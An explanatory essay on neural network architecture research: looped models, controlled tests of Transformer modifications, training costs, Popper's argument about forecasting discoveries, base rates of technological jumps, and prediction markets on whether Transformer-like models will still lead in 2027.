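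A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times. This adds computation without adding parameters, and some versions can run more loops on harder questions. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and found that extra loops improved its answers on reasoning tasks. The approach is related to latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of writing them as text, so people would be unable to read them.

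Looping saves parameters rather than compute. A 3-billion-parameter model that runs all its layers four times needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that looped models did slightly better for their size but slightly worse for their compute. To be more efficient in training, a looped model would have to beat a Transformer trained with the same total compute, not just one with the same number of parameters. Each loop can also add its own keys and values to the cache, which increases memory use during inference. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) has the loops share them to reduce this memory use.

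The start-up designs of 2026 are less radical than their announcements can make them seem. Besides K3, Raschka covers Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters. The surprises he lists include short convolutions and a different way of marking relative positions. These change parts of a familiar design, and a benchmark score for the finished model does not show how much each part contributed.

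### Testing a candidate fairly

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) independently tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and found that most did not improve results. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani et al., 2022) compared ten designs, including looped and mixture-of-experts Transformers, and found that the best design could change with scale.

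Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent repeated the 2021 exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter Transformer and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens. They also trained the baseline with three random seeds to measure how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After a correction for the number of tests, only two modifications were clearly better than the baseline, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. One of the two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of the three seeds.

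In the same experiment, replacing attention's softmax with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points, so loss alone is not enough to judge an architecture. A fair test of models with a fixed-size memory should also include recall from long texts, because an average over ordinary text can hide poor recall.

Tuning is harder to get right. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every version, which penalises any design that needs different ones. That may be why attention residuals, the new connection between layers in Kimi K3, lowered the average from 48.3 to 42.2 in the Tencent test. Moonshot found small but consistent improvements for about 4% more training cost, according to Raschka's summary of its technical report. The two teams may have used different versions or settings. A forecaster who had seen only the Tencent result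 would have dismissed a component that Moonshot chose for its largest model.

A convincing comparison would require tuning the candidate and the Transformer with equal effort, training both at several sizes over at least three or four powers of ten in compute, and repeating some runs to measure noise. It would also require reporting both exponents with their uncertainty, and running costs separately. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions. The measurements must be precise because, on Moonshot's fitted lines, a 1.16-fold gain lowers the loss by only about 0.8%, or 0.016 at a loss of 2.

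### What it costs to find and confirm an improvement

The xLSTM study used 3.2×10^23 FLOP in total. On H100s running at 30% utilisation and rented for about $3 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate Karpathy paid for nanochat, that would cost around $900,000. At the same rate, a single run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $28 million, and one the size of Grok 4's about $1.4 billion. These figures exclude staff and failed attempts.

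A reliable 1.16-fold gain could save a laboratory planning the largest run nearly $200 million, easily enough to justify a scaling study. But the laboratory could lose far more than that if the new design failed at a scale where nobody had tried it. Hybrids reduce this risk because a developer can keep some attention layers and change their proportion gradually. This may be one reason they have spread faster than pure state-space models.

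Finding an improvement has often taken much less compute than confirming it at full scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100s. However, among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

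Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his list counts innovations without weighting them by their gains, and it starts from ideas that two successful developers adopted. If the most valuable changes need scale, as the experiments with LSTMs suggest, the half of his innovations that fit on eight chips could account for much less than half of the progress. Small groups could still invent the next important architecture, but only a few large developers could measure its gains.

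## Predicting the next architecture: arguments, base rates and a wager

A laboratory can measure the gain from Mamba or a hybrid by training it at several sizes, but it can't do this for an architecture that hasn't been invented. Forecasters have instead counted earlier jumps, in AI and other fields, and placed bets with set dates. A well-known argument in philosophy seems to make such forecasting pointless.

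### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict how science will grow. He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out its next stage, as Marx thought he had done for the end of capitalism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out Popper's two premises, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict that growth. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

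The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, illustrates it with the internet. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of how the internet would work would have made that idea part of the knowledge of 1957. Similarly, a forecaster who could write down the Transformer's formula in 2016, and explain why a network needed no recurrence, would have invented the Transformer.

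Popper conceded that this was not a proof, but he offered a formal one elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. He extended the conclusion to whole societies. But if a laboratory has found a design and not announced it, the design is future knowledge only for outsiders, who may learn of it from leaks, hiring or published loss curves. OpenAI's staff, for example, could see their pretraining loss falling faster months before outsiders could.

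Popper himself also recognized that the argument leaves room for conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". A scaling law yields such predictions, giving the approximate loss if a developer trains a particular design with a given amount of compute. The argument also concerns the content of a discovery, so a forecaster can still estimate how often large architectural gains arrive, or how large they tend to be, without describing the next one. Similarly, a patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what anyone will invent.

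Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a bigger problem for such estimates. A law holds everywhere, while a trend only describes what happened under certain conditions and can change when they do. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but AI research is neither. Laboratories have far more compute than in 2017, and AI systems now do part of the research. Popper accepted that trends can be useful in practice, so forecasters can still use the historical rate of breakthroughs, as long as they recognize that they are assuming the conditions behind it will last.

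Popper's argument still appears in debates about AI. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani uses it against forecasts of a superintelligence revolution. Yet in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani relies on Popper to argue that we predict people's behaviour all the time, for instance when we apply supply and demand.

Even a published discovery can be hard to assess. Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech computer scientist who wrote a widely read annotated guide to the Transformer, told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that the design was obviously useful for translation right away. But he did not think he could have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning.

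### How often algorithms improve

The broadest count of algorithmic improvements comes from conventional computer science. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and over 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

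Such improvements are rare. The average family had 1.44 of them after its first algorithm, in some cases over many decades. Just under half of the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. One of the most dramatic improvements was in building the best possible search tree. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n³ steps for a problem of size n, and that same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes only about n log n. As of 2021, no exact method with better scaling had replaced it.

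The measured rate also depends on the size of the problem.

| Items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Cutting an algorithm from n steps to log₂ n reduces the work by a factor of 2 when n is 4 and a factor of 4 when n is 16. For one family of algorithms, which finds the closest match to an item, the total improvement is 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to grow with compute in a similar way.

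Sherry and Thompson conclude that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements", and that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field. This warning applies strongly to architecture, where forecasters have about one case to learn from.

The rates of improvement that Sherry and Thompson measured do not transfer to language models. They studied algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and each improvement gives the same answer in fewer steps. They found, for example, a 0.5% chance each year that an algorithm with n steps would replace one with n² steps. This figure does not apply to attention, whose computation also grows with n², because a state-space layer does not compute what an attention layer computes. Improvement also slowed after the 1970s, perhaps because some algorithms had reached the theoretical optimum, and nobody knows of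 such an optimum for language models. Their findings are still useful for showing that gains are very unequal, so an average is a poor forecast of the next one.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in progress across the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the old rate of progress would predict. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and was rising by two units a year. At that rate, a new record of 800 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so it is a 95-year jump.

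AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events clearly jumped ahead of a trend by more than a century's worth of progress, and 32% of the trends contain at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps, so they treat this share as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Replying to a critic, its author supposed that a third of these 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the technologies.

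Two of the trends concern AI. One is the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other is the error rate in image recognition. Neither contains a jump of even ten years, although AlexNet's victory in 2012 convinced many image recognition researchers that neural networks worked. This suggests that an invention can transform a field without breaking the trend on its main measure, but the evidence is weak because AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare with AlexNet.

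Some of the ten large jumps were foreseeable. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the intercontinental missile of 1957. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the time. Before 1957, rockets were improving faster than planes but could not yet cross the ocean. Anyone who followed their range and speed could have predicted that the record for the crossing would jump once rockets could make it. The superconductor discovered in 1987 was harder to foresee, because it worked at over 90 kelvin and physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30.

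A new architecture could resemble either case. Researchers could foresee a jump from a known design if its scaling line were steeper than the Transformer's. No hybrid with published scaling laws has a steeper line, so a foreseeable jump would have to come from another known design.

Grace also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the measurement. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was growing faster than that. The first transatlantic telegraph sent 98 words in 16 hours, a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

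In Overcoming Bias' *AI Architecture*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that past progress is the best basis for estimating future progress, and that recent advances in architecture, though exciting, are within the usual variation in how often such innovations come and how lumpy they are. He also reasons that algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware, so architecture, which is only part of algorithms, has probably contributed less. Hanson gives no count of past architectures to support his claim about variation, but he proposes a dataset that could be used to test it. The dataset would track how far each new architecture departs from what an uninformed observer would have expected.

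### What one or two jumps can tell a forecaster

A rough calculation shows how little the record of language modelling can settle. Suppose that large jumps arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2026 there was one jump in architecture, the Transformer. The simplest estimate of λ is therefore 1/14, or 0.07 a year, which gives a 30% chance of another jump within five years.

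However, one jump in 14 years is compatible with very different rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.40 jumps a year. At the lower rate, the chance of seeing at least one jump in 14 years would have been 2.5%, and at the higher rate, the chance of seeing no more than one would also have been 2.5%. The chance of a jump in the next five years could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 86%. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of counting.

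| What the forecaster counts | Jumps | Years | Chance within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures since 2012 | 1 | 14 | 30% | 1–86% |
| The same, plus reasoning models | 2 | 14 | 51% | 8–92% |
| Successors to the Transformer since mid-2017 | 0 | 9.5 | 0% | 0–86% |

The size of the next jump is even less certain. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 352-fold at 2023 compute levels in the revised MIT experiment, and Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training gave about a tenfold gain. If we treat the logarithms of these two gains as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the standard formula for a third draw gives a 50% chance that the next gain lies between 2.7-fold and 1,300-fold. The 95% interval spans 34 powers of ten, which is too wide to be useful.

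If the forecaster replaces 352 with the 9.6-fold estimate from the 2024 statistical study, the 95% interval shrinks to between 6-fold and 15-fold. The interval is this narrow because 9.6 and 10 happen to be close, although 9.6 describes loss on old test sets and 10 describes benchmark scores.

Adding the 113 families of algorithms or the 38 technological trends would narrow the intervals, but only if those cases resemble neural networks closely enough to share a rate with them. The forecaster has to judge whether they do, because the data don't show it.

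### The wager between Frankle and Rush

By October 2022 Rush had bet on the question with Jonathan Frankle, a machine learning researcher then at the start-up MosaicML. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model would still be the best at most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing, and Rush took the other side. A play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Is attention all you need?*, reproduces the proposition.

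Rush had reason to take the alternatives seriously. He had written an annotated guide to S4, an early state-space model, and told Potts that he had become interested in networks that need more efficient computation. Metaculus, a forecasting site, attached a summary of arguments to the same question. In favour of the alternatives, it lists Eagle 7B, an alternative model that had outscored some Transformers, and the amount of computation that attention requires on long texts. In favour of Frankle's side, it lists researchers' seven years of improvements to attention and the Transformers' lead on benchmarks. The short deadline also helps Frankle, because a rival had to be invented, tested and trained at the largest scale within about four years.

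The forecasters will_aldred and elifland posted the question on Metaculus in May 2024. These are the recorded probabilities that Frankle's side will win.

| Date | Site | Probability | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| Earlier in 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

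The Metaculus forecast rose, as one would expect when the deadline was approaching and no successor had appeared. The lower figures on Manifold are harder to explain. Traders there may have little reason to tie up play money for months to correct a price, and they may have worried about what "Transformer-like" means.

### Whether hybrids count

The definition of "Transformer-like" matters because the strongest challengers still contain attention. Kimi K3, with 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, qualifies if any attention is enough, but not if most of the layers that relate words to one another must use it. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes as the fastest open model in its size class, also mixes Mamba-2 layers with attention.

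According to a trader on Manifold who asked him, Rush said that a mixture of experts counts as a Transformer as long as the experts are Transformers. Another participant asked about Jamba, an early hybrid, and the reply seems to have been that a hybrid counts as a Transformer if the parts added to it would not be breakthroughs on their own. People could easily disagree about how that test applies to Mamba.

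The effect on the forecast is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a model without attention leads on the deadline, h the chance that a hybrid leads, and q the chance that the judges exclude hybrids. Frankle's chance of winning is then

1 − p − h·q

If p is 2% and h is 40%, both invented values, he has a 98% chance of winning if hybrids certainly count and a 58% chance if they certainly do not. With the same values, q would have to be 85% to produce Manifold's 64%. Doubt about the definition could therefore explain the gap between the two sites, but only if traders thought a hybrid had a good chance of leading and that the judges would probably reject it.

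Other markets use different criteria. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves in the Transformer's favour if the result is too close to call, and traders asked whether Mamba counted. *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts a "significant fusion" of a Transformer with other components as a new architecture, provided the model is also much better in some important way. That market, which had only three traders, stood at 46% in August 2025.

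In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, Frankle looks very likely to win if hybrids count. No model without attention is a visible contender for the lead, and K3 trailed the best closed models when Moonshot released it. If hybrids do not count, the result depends on the architectures of the leading closed models. Their developers do not publish full designs, so the judges might have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them.

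### Those who expect a successor

In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students that he would bet on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and notes that Altman did not claim to have found such an architecture. But an automated news summary, gentic.news' *Sam Altman Teases 'Massive Upgrade' AI Architecture, Compares Impact to Transformers* (2026), reported that one "is coming".

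Altman gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong. The size of the gain he predicted is also unclear, because published measurements of the Transformer's own gain range from about twofold over the best recurrent translation system to several hundredfold over a plain LSTM. Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on scale, reads the remark as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scale. But Altman could expect a better architecture while the existing ones kept improving, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had started to fall faster the month before.

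OpenAI then hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer and a leader of Google's Gemini models, to look for a successor architecture. It told staff on 17 June 2026 that he was joining, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said Shazeer would head architecture research, according to 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026). The same article explains why a successor might be useful, citing a Google DeepMind paper on the Transformer's difficulty tracking a changing situation. A model can look back over everything in a conversation and still give contradictory hints in a number-guessing game, because it keeps no single running record of the facts.

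Jerry Tworek of OpenAI and a former model lead at Google have both left to work on the next generation of architectures, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Tworek was once among OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning, but now thinks it has not led to human-level general intelligence. Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of the start-up Pathway, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that her company is trying to build models that reason internally and learn from experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that so few alternatives appeared earlier because scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone did the same thing (quoted in genfutures, *The Post-Transformer Era*).

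These people know the field well, and several have staked their careers on the search. Their commitment is good evidence of a serious search but weaker evidence that it will succeed soon, since founders need investors to believe in a successor. Known weaknesses are also a poor guide to what will replace a design. In 2017, the best-known weakness of recurrent networks was at least as much a reason to try convolutions as to try attention.

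### Reasons to expect the Transformer to last

One trader on Manifold sold a position against the Transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop searching for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. The record since 2024 partly supports this view. Reasoning models brought a very large gain without a new architecture, and a laboratory that can improve its existing design this much has less need to replace it. But OpenAI appointed a head of architecture research, which suggests that the search has not stopped.

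Cost is another obstacle. A trader in the related Manifold market would be surprised if laboratories paid for a large training run on a new architecture. Moonshot paid for one with K3, but that model kept attention in a quarter of its layers. A design without attention would be riskier, and it would have to compete with Transformers, which benefit from software and chips that engineers have spent years adapting to them.

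Shazeer said on an earlier podcast, according to 字母榜, that an improvement in a small model may disappear in the largest training run, and that tricks that work separately may not work together. At full scale, researchers have only one run from which to judge which part helped. The controlled tests at Tencent are consistent with his account.

The Transformer may also survive by taking on features of rival architectures. Developers have already added mixture of experts, new ways of marking word order and, in hybrids, recurrent memory. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* accepts a list of modifications to a core of self-attention, and in September 2025 it gave a 63% chance that the best public model would still qualify. If change continues in small steps, two forecasters could agree on every technical detail of the leading model in 2030 and still disagree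 about whether it had replaced the Transformer. OpenAI seems to be preparing for the Transformer to be either replaced or extended. According to 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, Shazeer's job is to explore new architectures and to develop the existing one further.
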